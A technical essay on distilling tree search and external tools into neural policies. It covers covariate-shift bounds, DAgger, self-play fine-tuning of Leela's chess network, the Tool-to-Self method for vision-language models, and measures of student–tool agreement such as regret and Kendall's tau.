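The classical analysis of covariate shift gives a bound on how much it can cost. Suppose a task lasts H steps and each step earns up to one point. On the situations that the tool itself reaches, the student picks a different action from the tool with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, the student is in exactly the situations that the tool would have reached, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case the student never recovers and loses the points for step t and every later step, which is H − t + 1 points. Adding up the steps gives

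expected loss ≤ ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε · H(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.01 and H = 80, this bound is 32.4 of the 80 available points. If the same average error rate were concentrated at the start, the bound would rise to ε · H², or 64 points. A student that lost one point per mistake and recovered immediately would lose only 0.8 points. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the worst-case loss.

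Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the classical bound as R · H · ε, where R is the range of the total reward, H is the number of moves and ε is the student's error rate. The bound grows with the square of H only if R grows with H. Chess and Go award points only at the end of the game, so R stays the same however long the game lasts. In chess R is 1, so a student that makes 80 moves with an error rate of 0.01 can lose at most 0.8 points per game compared with its teacher. If its mistakes were independent, it would depart from the teacher at least once in 55% of games (1 − 0.99^80).

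Even this bound is a worst case, and actual results can be far from it. The bound is useless for the Hex student trained on visit shares, which at first disagreed with the search almost half the time. At that point, the student was only 120 Elo weaker than after further training, when it matched the search. A player 120 Elo weaker than its opponent would score about a third of the points, so most of the student's disagreements must have done little harm.

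### Labelling the student's own mistakes

The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The student trains on the tool's play and then acts for itself. The tool labels every situation the student reaches with the action the tool would have taken. The student retrains on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. As described in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the tool can also choose a share β of the actions during data collection, and the student chooses the rest.

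Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The method suits tools well because a search can label any position at any time, though each label takes computation, while a person soon tires of correcting a bad driver.

DAgger's guarantee depends on what Foster and colleagues call the recoverability μ, the most that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound has μ in place of R. In the 80-step task, if no mistake can lose more than one point, the bound falls from 64 points to 0.8. If a single mistake can lose everything, μ equals R and the guarantee is no better than before. In chess, for example, a player who has lost the queen for nothing usually can't recover, however good the advice from then on.

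Three rounds of further training with DAgger made the Hex student 120 Elo stronger. More data from any source would have helped somewhat, so correcting covariate shift doesn't account for the whole gain. The student's games also took less computation to produce, because choosing a move required one network evaluation instead of a search.

### When the square is avoidable

Foster and colleagues argue that plain copying is better than its reputation. They analysed students that minimise the logarithmic loss −log P(a* | s), the loss that the best-move chess students used. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, such a student falls short of its teacher by at most

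8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded games and |Π| is the number of different policies that the student could learn. The length of the game doesn't appear. If every step earns a reward, R grows in proportion to H, so the shortfall grows with H and not with its square.

The proof counts games that contain any disagreement rather than individual mistakes. The tool and the student follow the same path until they first disagree, so the share of games with a disagreement is the same whichever one is playing. The logarithmic loss summed over a game gives the log-probability of the tool's whole sequence of moves, so training directly improves the student's fit to complete games.

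This result changes how many recorded games are needed to bring the error down in long tasks. Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that queries the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better in general. A student with a given error rate is no safer, so the worked example with ε = 0.01 still holds.

The result assumes that the student uses the same weights at every step, as ordinary networks do, and that the teacher is deterministic. A search that always plays its most visited move qualifies, but one that samples moves in proportion to their visits does not. With a random teacher and rewards at every step, the number of games needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

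The student must also be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly. This assumption is the most likely to fail when the teacher is a search, because the student is usually much too small to reproduce everything the search computes. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, but the teachers were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which another network can plausibly copy in full. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not account for practical complications such as a student that can't match its teacher. Since labeling the student's positions with a tool takes only some computation, it seems sensible even where, in theory, it may not be necessary.

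### Retraining Leela's network for play without search

In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove both mismatches from a strong chess network. They started from Leela Chess Zero's released Chessformer, which had learned from the visit counts of a search, and had it play against itself with no search at any stage. The network therefore trained on positions from its own play, and its training signal came from whether its moves improved its chances.

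After each move, the network's value estimates v, on a scale from 0 to 1, give an advantage:

advantage = (1 − v(next position)) − v(current position)

The next position's value measures the opponent's chances, so the formula subtracts it from 1 to get the player's. If the player's chances were 0.50 before the move and the opponent's are 0.35 after it, the advantage is (1 − 0.35) − 0.50 = 0.15. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

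This method learns only from moves that the network samples. If a good move's probability falls to almost nothing, the network never plays it and never finds out that it was good. Reinforcement learning usually counters this with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over all the moves. In chess most legal moves are bad, so Miłosz and colleagues used the original network as a guide to which moves deserve to stay in play. They added the penalty

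0.01 · KL(original network ‖ new network)

This is the forward direction, which heavily penalizes dropping promising moves. Grill and colleagues found the same direction implicit in the search, though they call it "reversed" because most methods of this kind put the new policy first.

Each run took 2,000 training steps, with 1,024 positions per step. The table gives the runs in which the network also sampled its moves more sharply once its value estimate indicated the game was decided. The Elo changes have margins of about 8 points, or 9 in the last row.

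| Training after the original network | Puzzles solved | Elo change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.06% | +9.8 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.90% | −5.8 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | 94.83% | +16.2 |
| Self-play, forward KL | 94.87% | +11.7 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | −258 |

The puzzle improvement is small but well outside the margin of error for 100,000 puzzles. With the forward-KL penalty, the success rate on forced mates in four moves also rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. The best forward-KL run, which did not use the adaptive sampling, gained 16.6 Elo and solved 94.72% of puzzles, so the reverse-KL penalty did just as well. The gains in playing strength are less certain. Miłosz and colleagues tried many settings with one run each, and they acknowledge that picking the best inflates its apparent gain.

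The network trained only on puzzle solutions had the same number of training steps as the others, but in 1,000 games against the original network it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. The researchers, who also tested it on puzzles it had never seen, attribute the losses to training on a fixed set of outside positions rather than positions from the network's own games.

The penalties differed more in how much variety they preserved. Without a penalty, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four moves, counting both players' moves. On puzzles rated 2400 or higher, the geometric mean probability of playing the whole solution was 0.199 for the original network, 0.236 with the forward penalty, 0.178 with the reverse penalty, and 0.010 with no penalty. Lost variety makes no difference to a network that always plays its top move, but it matters if training will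 continue, because later training can only reinforce moves that the network still tries.

Self-play corrected mistakes only in positions where the original network had come close to choosing the right move. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions, and the version trained with the forward penalty chose the right move in 1,595 of those.

| Original probability of the right move | Wrong positions | Corrected |
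|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 390 | none |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Over 0.30 | 2,208 | about 41% |

In 71% of the positions the network got wrong, the right move was its second choice. Other researchers have found signs that such networks compute a winning move internally but play another, which would fit this pattern. The table gives anyone distilling a search a reason to check how much probability the student assigns to the tool's move when it plays a different one. If the student still gives that move a fair probability, a little training on the student's own games may make it the first choice. If the probability is almost zero, a short run of such training probably won't help, and the student needs new labels or the search itself.

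In the study, removing both mismatches gained at most 17 Elo, while search adds well over a thousand points in Braun's system and about two thousand in AlphaGo Zero. This comparison is rough because the networks and rating pools differ, and 2,000 steps is a short run, so longer training might gain more. But so far there is little evidence that a searchless network is weak mainly because it learned from the wrong targets or positions.

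### Which parts of the tree to keep

AlphaGo Zero learns only from the visit counts at the top of each tree and discards everything below. In robotics, where each simulation is slow, *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the rest of the tree. The robot packs objects into a shelf and has to leave room for later ones. During training, MCTS tries sequences of grasps and placements in a physics simulator. Afterwards, the robot works without search or the simulator. A policy network proposes several actions, and the robot takes the one that a value network scores as most likely to lead to success.

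Training the policy on every action that the robot could physically carry out gave a 52.8% success rate in the next round of search, compared with 32.3% for training it only on actions from plans that packed every object. The second method left out many plans that went well for several steps and then failed.

The evidence for this choice is thin. The results overlap heavily, with reported spreads of ±38.9 and ±24.9 percentage points, and the larger set had 8,655 examples against 1,868. The comparison also measures how well each policy guides another search, not how well it acts alone. A policy that acts alone may well do better with the narrower set, because it has no search or value network to reject the mediocre actions it proposes.

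Without search, the policy alone solved 13.3% of 15 new shelf-packing tasks before distillation and 46.7% after two rounds. The success rate was 80% when the value network chose among the policy's proposals. The value network learned to predict what fraction of the search's continuations from each action succeeded. Saha and colleagues note that this estimates the chance of success with a search, so the robot may overrate actions that it could follow up successfully only by searching.

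## Withdrawing a tool during training, and what cannot be absorbed

The shelf-packing robot had a search and a simulator throughout training but neither afterwards. Engineers can also withdraw a tool gradually, so that the student practises without it while training can still correct its mistakes. How much the student absorbs depends partly on the method. With any method, though, it can't reproduce answers that depend on information it never sees or, in one pass through the network, answers that take more computation than one pass can do.

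### When the tool sees more than the student

Let X be the student's input, T the tool's answer and f(X) the student's answer. For a particular input x, the tool's answer may still vary, because the tool also reads something else. Let m(x) be the tool's average answer over those cases. The student's expected squared error on x splits into two parts:

E[(T − f(x))² | x] = Var(T | x) + (m(x) − f(x))²

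There is no cross term, because T − m(x) averages to zero for any given x. Training can reduce only the second part, which disappears when the student outputs m(x). Averaged over all inputs, the best possible student still has an error of

E[ Var(T | X) ]

The chess student that reads the board without the game's history is subject to this limit. Suppose that in one out of ten games that reach a certain board, an otherwise winning move would repeat the position for the third time and draw. A tool that knows the history gives the move a value of 0.50 in those games and 1.00 in the rest. The average is 0.95, and the variance is

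0.1 × (0.50 − 0.95)² + 0.9 × (1.00 − 0.95)² = 0.0225

The best student therefore has a root-mean-square error of 0.15 on this board, and its answer of 0.95 is wrong in every game.

A student that copies actions has a similar ceiling. At best, it picks the tool's most frequent action for each input, so its agreement with the tool is at most the average of max P(a | X) over the inputs. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) derives this ceiling for a student that chooses which measurement to take next, taught by a program that already has access to the results and the correct label. To estimate the ceiling, one finds the inputs most similar to each input and checks how often the tool chose the same action for them. Similar inputs aren't identical, so real differences between them can be counted as ambiguity.

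*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the corresponding result for students that match the teacher's probabilities using the forward KL divergence. Given its input Z, the best student outputs the average of the teacher's distributions over the possible values of the hidden information R. The remaining divergence is the conditional mutual information I(A; R | Z), which measures how much R reveals about the teacher's action A beyond what Z reveals.

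*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a student writes a string of random bits and a checker accepts it only if all the bits are equal. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished string and recommends that bit at every position. With ten bits, the teacher always passes and the student passes in 2 out of 1,024 attempts. But from the student's side, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best match to the teacher is the coin flip it already uses, and training changes nothing. The task is easy, since a student that repeated its first bit would always pass, but matching this teacher never leads the student to that solution.

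There is no information gap between teacher and student if the student's input determines everything the teacher sees. *ViCuR* (2026) makes this argument for visual cues. A cue that a program could compute from the image adds no information, although the student still has to learn to extract it.

### When the answer takes too much computation

A pass through a network performs a fixed number of operations however hard the input is, while a search can run longer on a larger problem. Crasmaru (2026), in *Searching for Primes*, tested how much this difference matters by turning factoring into a one-player board game. Tokens on an N-by-N board carry weights that add up to the product of two primes. A move can split a token into two tokens of half the weight, and the player wins when the pattern of occupied rows and columns encodes the two primes in binary. On a 4-by-4 board, for instance, the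 starting position for 143 leads to a pattern that encodes 11 and 13.

The starting position determines the two primes, so the student isn't missing any information. Crasmaru trained small networks, the largest with 1.2 million parameters, on the moves of a program that was told the primes. The networks saw the board and the number of 1s in each prime's binary form. The table gives the best network at each size.

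| N | Moves matching the program's | Games solved by the network alone | Games solved with MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97% | 70% | 49 of 50 |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 95% | 5% | 2 of 5 |
| 64 | 93% | 0% | not tested |

Most moves follow a simple rule that the network learns easily. A few later moves depend on the primes, and one mistake there loses the game. At N = 16 a game takes about 60 moves, so 95% accuracy per move would solve about 5% of games (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05), which matches the share solved. When Crasmaru gave a network the final pattern as an extra input at N = 12, it solved every game, so the part it couldn't do on its own was finding the factors.

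There are only about 4.6 million possible products at N = 16, few enough to store in a table, so a larger network might solve more of these games. But each extra binary digit roughly doubles the number of primes, and a network of fixed size can't keep solving the games as N grows unless factoring is far easier than anyone has found. The same growth limits the search too, at slightly larger N. At N = 16 the search spent up to 20,000 simulations on each of about 60 moves. The hard games it solved had only around 200,000 candidate pairs of primes, so testing every pair would have taken less computation. The experiment shows that extra computation can make up for a weak policy, but it doesn't show that tree search is a good way to factor.

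### Writing out the steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. If the model writes down intermediate results, later passes can read them. Total computation and working memory then grow with the length of the text, so the limit for a single pass no longer applies to the whole answer. However, generating the extra text takes time, and saving time was often the reason for dropping the tool.

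Schultz and colleagues trained a model to carry out a tree search within a single answer. They built chess search trees up to three moves deep, labelled the positions with Stockfish, and wrote each tree out as text, one branch after another, followed by the chosen move. After training on these texts, the model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when asked for larger trees. In one position, its first estimates favoured the wrong move, but the tree it then wrote led it to the only winning one.

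A model can also add passes without generating text. DiffuSearch, the chess model that corrects a predicted continuation over 20 steps, chose moves 14% more accurately than a policy with MCTS, according to Ye and colleagues.

But writing out a search doesn't always help. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that on Sudoku and a number puzzle called CountDown, models trained to write out a search with backtracking did not always beat models that simply produced several separate answers. Training on detailed search records could also limit a model to the recorded strategy and make its answers needlessly long. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models playing a board game wrote out deep searches but did not act on the deeper parts. A long written analysis is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed the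 search. A better test is whether the model's choices improve when it writes more.

### On-policy distillation in language models

The simplest way to distil a language model is to train the student on texts that the teacher wrote. In use, though, the student continues its own text, including its own mistakes, which is a case of covariate shift. *On-policy distillation* has the student write the answer. At every token, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token, and the student trains to match them:

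loss = average over the tokens t of KL(teacher's probabilities at t ‖ student's probabilities at t)

This method is close to DAgger, with each token as an action and the preceding text as the state. Some versions use the reverse KL divergence. The teacher corrects every token, whereas reinforcement learning from a checker usually gives one score for a whole answer.

A chess engine or a chart reader can't give probabilities for the next word of an unfinished sentence, but a language model that has read the tool's output can. In *on-policy self-distillation*, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem together with extra material, such as a tool's output or a worked solution, while the student sees only the problem. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that this arrangement creates the mutual-information gap, which doesn't arise with an ordinary external teacher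 that sees only what the student sees.

Hossain and colleagues measured where seeing a worked solution helps a model. They cut off answers to mathematics problems partway and had a 1.7-billion-parameter model finish them. When the original answer had ended wrongly, the model reached the correct result in 37% of continuations by itself and in 77% with the solution. When the original had ended correctly, it did so in 95% and 99%. The teacher's advantage was therefore mostly on failed answers, where the student had the least chance of reproducing the teacher's reasoning.

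However, standard self-distillation spent about 70% of its training on answers that never reached a verified result, mostly because they hit the length limit. Its average gain on three mathematics competitions was 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.98 for the 4-billion model and 0.14 for the 8-billion model. Hossain and colleagues then had the student try each problem eight times and trained it only on its shortest correct answer. Instead of the worked solution, the teacher read another of the student's attempts, usually an incorrect one. This method improved on the original models by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes, but it required generating many more answers.

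A mathematics problem determines its answer, so a student with enough computation could derive the worked solution's result, which means the result isn't strictly hidden information. But for a student that can't derive it, the result acts much like a hidden fact, and training pushes the student to guess. If computation is the obstacle, larger models should lose less from lacking the solution, and they did. With 4 billion parameters, the figures for failed answers were 50% without the solution and 67% with it.

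*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that extra material is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise it rather than learn from it. A reading of one bar in a chart should therefore carry less of this risk than the final answer to the question.

### What ordinary tool training leaves behind

Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, often call tools to crop an image, read small print or turn a chart into a table. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) began by asking how much of what these tools do a model learns to do itself when training doesn't aim for this. They trained the same starting model four times with tools and four times without, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely.

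The version with tools learned faster and peaked at a score of 0.76, against 0.72 for the other, but then declined while the other kept improving. Cui and colleagues also tracked the tool gap, the difference between accuracy with and without tools, using a comparison introduced by Ma and colleagues. The gap peaked at 0.064 after 125 training steps and later fell to 0.036, which suggested that the model had learned to do some of what the tools did.

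To find out which work it could take over, they built a probe based on the information limit:

1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong alone but right when it reads the tool's output.
2. Shrink each image to the resolution that the model's image encoder receives, enlarge it again, and run the tool on the result.
3. Check whether the new output still leads the model to the right answer. If so, the evidence survived and is recoverable from the model's input. If not, the tool was using detail that the model never received.

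Suppose a text-reading tool correctly reads a price tag in a full-size photograph. If the tool can still read the price after the photograph has been shrunk and enlarged again, the model can in principle learn to read it too. No training will recover the digits if they have blurred into one patch, the small square of pixels that the encoder treats as one unit. In the study, the boundary between learnable and unlearnable text was near the size of a single patch.

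Cui and colleagues then measured absorption, which they call the internalisation rate, as the share of the collected questions that the tool-trained model solves without tools but the model trained without tools does not. Absorption peaked at about 0.19 near step 163 and fell to 0.14 for questions with recoverable evidence, but stayed at about 0.02 for those with lost evidence. When they gave the model larger images, so that the missing detail reached the encoder, the lost-evidence questions became nearly as absorbable as the rest.

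The measure counts only questions on which the tool-trained model does better, so random differences between two models would also produce a positive rate. The 0.02 rate for lost evidence gives a rough idea of this noise, but the noise may be higher for recoverable questions, which a model can more easily get right by luck. The probe may overestimate the detail available to the model, because the encoder's own layers may discard some of what survives resizing, or underestimate it, because a text reader may cope worse with a blurred image than a trained model would. Even so, the difference between 0.19 and 0.02, together with the effect of larger images, is good evidence that missing detail was a barrier.

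### The Tool-to-Self recipe

Because models absorbed little through ordinary training and then lost some of it, Cui and colleagues designed a method that directly trains the model to absorb the tools. The three tools were a text reader, a program that turns charts into tables, and an object detector that crops the region it finds. The student was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

If a training example failed the probe, they raised the image resolution until it passed, or discarded the example if that wasn't possible. They produced the target outputs by running the tools on the image as the encoder receives it, so the student never had to predict detail missing from that image. Training then had four parts.

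Ordinary training on tool-use examples teaches the model to write the reasoning and the request, but leaves the tool's reply out of the loss. Cui and colleagues added a loss on the reply, with a weight of 0.1, so the model learned to predict the tool's replies before reinforcement learning began.

**Lowering the probability that the tool answers.** During reinforcement learning, the model kept sending requests to the tool, but the probability of an answer fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 of 600 steps. When the tool didn't answer, the model wrote the reply itself and continued from it. The tool still ran, hidden from the model, to provide a reference, so the method saves tool calls only after training.

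**Rewarding fidelity.** The model earned a reward for a correct final answer, plus half the average similarity between its replies and the tools' real replies. Each tool had its own similarity measure. The similarity reward gave the model something to learn from even when all its final answers were wrong.

**Distilling from the same model with the true output.** A copy of the current model read the real tool's output and gave next-token probabilities along the student's own text, and the student trained to match them. Suppose the student has written that a bar stands at some value and gives 45 a probability of 0.40 and 40 a probability of 0.60. After reading the true table, the same model gives 0.95 and 0.05. The forward divergence is

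0.95 · log(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.60) ≈ 0.70

and training lowers it by moving probability to 45. The researchers skipped any example in which the model still got the answer wrong after reading the real output.

By the end, the student's replies had an average fidelity of 0.783. Its accuracy kept improving after step 500, when it no longer received real output.

### Which parts of the recipe mattered

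Cui and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time. The table shows absorption for recoverable questions at the end of training and the average score on 11 of the study's 13 benchmarks.

| Version | Score | Absorption | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.783 |
| No training on tool output at the start | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.486 |
| No fidelity reward | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.618 |
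| No self-distillation | 73.6 | 0.35 | 0.721 |
| Neither fidelity reward nor self-distillation | 72.1 | 0.16 | 0.552 |
| Tools withdrawn along a curve | 73.9 | 0.39 | 0.768 |
| Tools cut off suddenly at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.665 |
| Charge for each tool call | 71.9 | 0.13 | – |
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 70.8 | – | – |

Gradual withdrawal worked much better than a sudden cutoff, but it did little by itself. Without the fidelity reward and self-distillation, the gradual schedule gave an absorption of 0.16, hardly more than the 0.14 from ordinary tool training. Removing both signals lowered absorption by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, so each seems to partly compensate when the other is missing. The figures have no error margins, and small differences, such as that between a linear and a curved schedule, may be noise.

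Penalizing each tool call worked worst, though it is an obvious way to reduce a model's dependence on a tool. The penalty discourages calls but gives the model no incentive to learn what the tool would have returned. A drop in calls alone therefore does not show that the model no longer needs the tool.

After training with the full method, the model still wrote tool requests and answered them itself. The fidelity reward may encourage this, because it is zero when there are no replies to compare. The requests do no harm if they help the model decide what to look for, but the extra text takes time to generate. Inference was still 3.6 times faster than with real tools. Turning the tools off and removing the instructions about them from the prompt lowered average accuracy by less than 1.6% in relative terms. Cui and colleagues say that keeping the instructions avoids this loss, so most of it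 may come from the changed prompt rather than the missing tools.

They also tested whether training had added an ability or only made an existing one easier to reach. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. If the original model already had the ability, it should have caught up as the number of samples grew. The trained model stayed ahead on the three benchmarks they tried.

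### Where real tools stayed ahead

Some models that call tools at inference still beat Tool-to-Self. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the best of them, DeepEyesV2, scored 88.2 against Tool-to-Self's 81.2. On V*, which asks about small details in large images, Mini-o3 scored 88.2 against 85.2. DeepEyesV2 also led 77.9 to 75.5 on a benchmark of 4K images.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the tools had access to detail that the encoder discards. This is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. On a benchmark of 8K images, where the encoder should discard even more, Tool-to-Self scored 74.0 and DeepEyesV2 scored 73.8. Tool-to-Self's largest gain over reinforcement learning without tools, 11.9 points, was also on V*, although part of that gain came from the comparison model falling below its starting score. The rival systems differed in training as well as tools, so their lead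 doesn't show what the tools alone contributed. Running the probe on each benchmark's failures would show how many a higher resolution could fix.

A team with a similar system could run the probe before training. If most of the tool's useful outputs can be recovered from the input the student sees, absorption is worth trying. Otherwise, the team has to improve the input or keep the tool.

### Tree search distilled into a language model

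A visual tool often answers in one step, but a tree search compares many continuations, so a language model that replaces the search has to learn some of that comparison as well as the result. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tried a simple version of this on chess puzzles. Stockfish supplied the best line of play, and a large language model turned it into a short explanation, written as though the model were discovering the solution. The student model, C1, was trained on about 40,000 of these explanations and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct first move.

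The 4-billion-parameter student, C1, got almost no answers right before training. It solved 40.9% of 900 puzzles after learning from the explanations and 48.1% after reinforcement learning. The model that wrote the explanations solved 40.8% without Stockfish's help. C1 used about 178 tokens per puzzle, while many general models used thousands.

C1's skill at puzzles did not carry over to whole games. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that C1 lost all 32 games it played against engines of varying strength. In ordinary positions, its first move avoided a serious mistake only 38.8% of the time. Training on explanations of single winning lines in puzzles apparently did little to help it choose moves when there was no combination to find.

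Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, QUEEN, learned from a search over its own explanations. It joins a language model with 3 billion parameters to the chess network of Leela, so that the language model can read the network's internal representation of the board. After initial training, each round of distillation had five steps:

1. The model explains a position and proposes three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst one.
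2. The model explains the position that follows each of these moves.
3. If it recommends a mistake in one of those positions, the search moves there and repeats the process.
4. Another language model combines the three later explanations into a new explanation of the first position.
5. Stockfish compares the old and new lines where they first differ. The student trains on the new explanation only if its move is legal and no worse.

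This resembles the AlphaGo Zero loop, with explanations in place of visit counts, but Stockfish screens the training data. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on a scale tied to Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730 in fast games. Each rating comes from 32 games, so the margin of error is probably around 100 points or more. The rating fell from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large to be noise. In use, QUEEN runs without Stockfish or a search program, though its explanations cover an average of 30 half-moves, which gives it many passes of computation.

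It is less clear that QUEEN absorbed the search itself. Leela's network plays better alone than with the language model, so some of the gain may come from learning to express what the network had already computed. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this in 1,000 positions, and QUEEN chose Leela's move in only 46.2% of them. But they had picked positions with at least five nearly equal moves, so a student that followed Leela whenever the choice mattered could still often choose a different move. Comparing the two before and after the seven rounds, in positions with one clearly best move, would be more informative.

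A model trained on the results of a search may still need the search. *Policy of Thoughts* (Jiao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) runs MCTS on a single programming problem, tests the candidate programs, and uses the results to train a small set of extra weights. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on a set of recent programming problems from 27.4% to 49.7%. But the system deletes the extra weights after each problem, so it has to run the search and the tests again for the next one.

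## Measuring agreement with the tool

Engineers can score a student's agreement with its tool in several ways, and two scores can rank the same students in opposite orders.

### Five measures

Researchers who study distillation between networks often call the share of cases in which student and teacher make the same first choice *fidelity*. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, note that it is often lower than people expect. In one experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), the student had the same design as its teacher, an image classifier, and could have matched it perfectly. As the researchers added training images, fidelity rose but test accuracy fell. With large models, where the teacher was much more accurate than the student, higher fidelity went with higher accuracy. A student trained on a strong search is also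 usually much less accurate than its teacher.

Counting only matches with the tool's first choice doesn't measure how good the student's other choices were, so Mészáros and colleagues also counted how often their chess student chose one of Stockfish's best few moves. In ordinary test positions, it chose a top-three move 79.5% of the time and a top-ten move 94.2% of the time. Choosing one of the top few is easier when there are few legal moves. On Chess960 starting positions, which allow at most 20, the student found Stockfish's first choice only 22.7% of the time but a top-ten move 88.8% of the time.

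*Kendall's tau* compares two complete rankings by looking at every pair of actions:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Suppose the tool ranks four moves W, X, Y, Z. A student that ranks them X, W, Y, Z has five of the six pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A student that ranks them W, X, Z, Y also scores 0.67, although it agrees with the tool on the best move and swaps only the two worst.

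When both systems give probabilities, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids the KL divergence's dependence on order by comparing each distribution with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69). In the three-move position, the divergence from the search's visit shares is 0.01 for the trained student and 0.11 for the student that puts 0.998 on move C. However, no divergence measures how much a difference harms play.

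*Calibration* concerns the student's value estimates. Engineers sort the predictions into groups of similar size and compare each group's average prediction with its average result, or with the tool's average value:

calibration error = Σ (share of cases in group) × |average prediction − average result|

Positions that the student values at 0.80 add no calibration error if they score 0.80 on average. But a student that outputs 0.50 for every position also has no calibration error on a balanced test set, so good calibration doesn't mean that the student distinguishes won positions from lost ones.

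*Regret* is the value lost by following the student instead of the tool:

regret(s) = Q(s, tool's action) − Q(s, student's action)

The tool supplies values for both the move played and its own choice. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives the example of a chess move that an engine rates 0.19 pawns below its own choice. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) uses exact matches with the engine's choice as its main measure of human play and the loss in pawns as a check.

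Pawns are a poor unit for averaging because the same loss matters more in a close game. Under the Lichess formula, a player who drops a pawn in an equal position loses about 9 percentage points of winning chances, while a player who goes from ten pawns ahead to nine loses about 1. Averaging the loss in winning chances avoids this problem. Regret still scores each move as if the tool will play the rest of the game, so a sacrifice can score too well when the student would not know how to follow it up.

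### Ten positions

Suppose a student and a rival each choose a move in ten positions. The second column gives the difference in value between the tool's best and second-best moves, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Position | Gap | Student's move | Regret | Rival's move | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | same | 0 | same | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | different | 0.01 | same | 0 |
| 3 | 0.00 | different | 0 | same | 0 |
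| 4 | 0.03 | same | 0 | same | 0 |
| 5 | 0.00 | different | 0 | same | 0 |
| 6 | 0.04 | same | 0 | same | 0 |
| 7 | 0.45 | same | 0 | different | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.01 | different | 0.01 | same | 0 |
| 9 | 0.40 | same | 0 | different | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.01 | different | 0.01 | same | 0 |

The student matches the tool in five positions, and the rival matches it in eight. But the student's average regret is 0.003 and the rival's is 0.085, about 28 times as much. The student differs from the tool only where the two best moves are nearly equal, while the rival chooses the wrong move in the only two positions where the choice matters.

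If we weight each position by its gap, the agreement scores reverse as well. The gaps total 0.97. The student matches the tool on positions whose gaps total 0.94, or 97% of the weight, and the rival matches it on positions whose gaps total 0.12, or 12%.

Match rates do not reliably rise with strength in real data either. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often Stockfish chose the same move as human players. Stockfish matched them more often at search depth 1 than at depth 5, where it is much stronger, but less often at depth 1 than at depth 15.

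### Which situations to test

Average agreement depends heavily on the mix of test cases. Suppose 40% of a test set is common openings that the student has seen many times. If the student matches the tool on 99% of those and 55% of the rest, its overall agreement is 72.6%, which describes neither group. Removing duplicates and any test cases that also appear in the training data leaves an agreement rate of 55%.

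New cases also vary in difficulty, so it helps to report them in groups, which can be based on the gap between the two best moves. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) uses that gap and five other measures, including the spread between the first and fourth moves and how much the engine's evaluation changes as it searches deeper. Not all six separated the two sets of positions the paper compared, so grouping by a single measure could miss a real difference. Within each group, engineers can report regret, or weight agreement by the gap, so that decisions where a mistake does more harm count for more.

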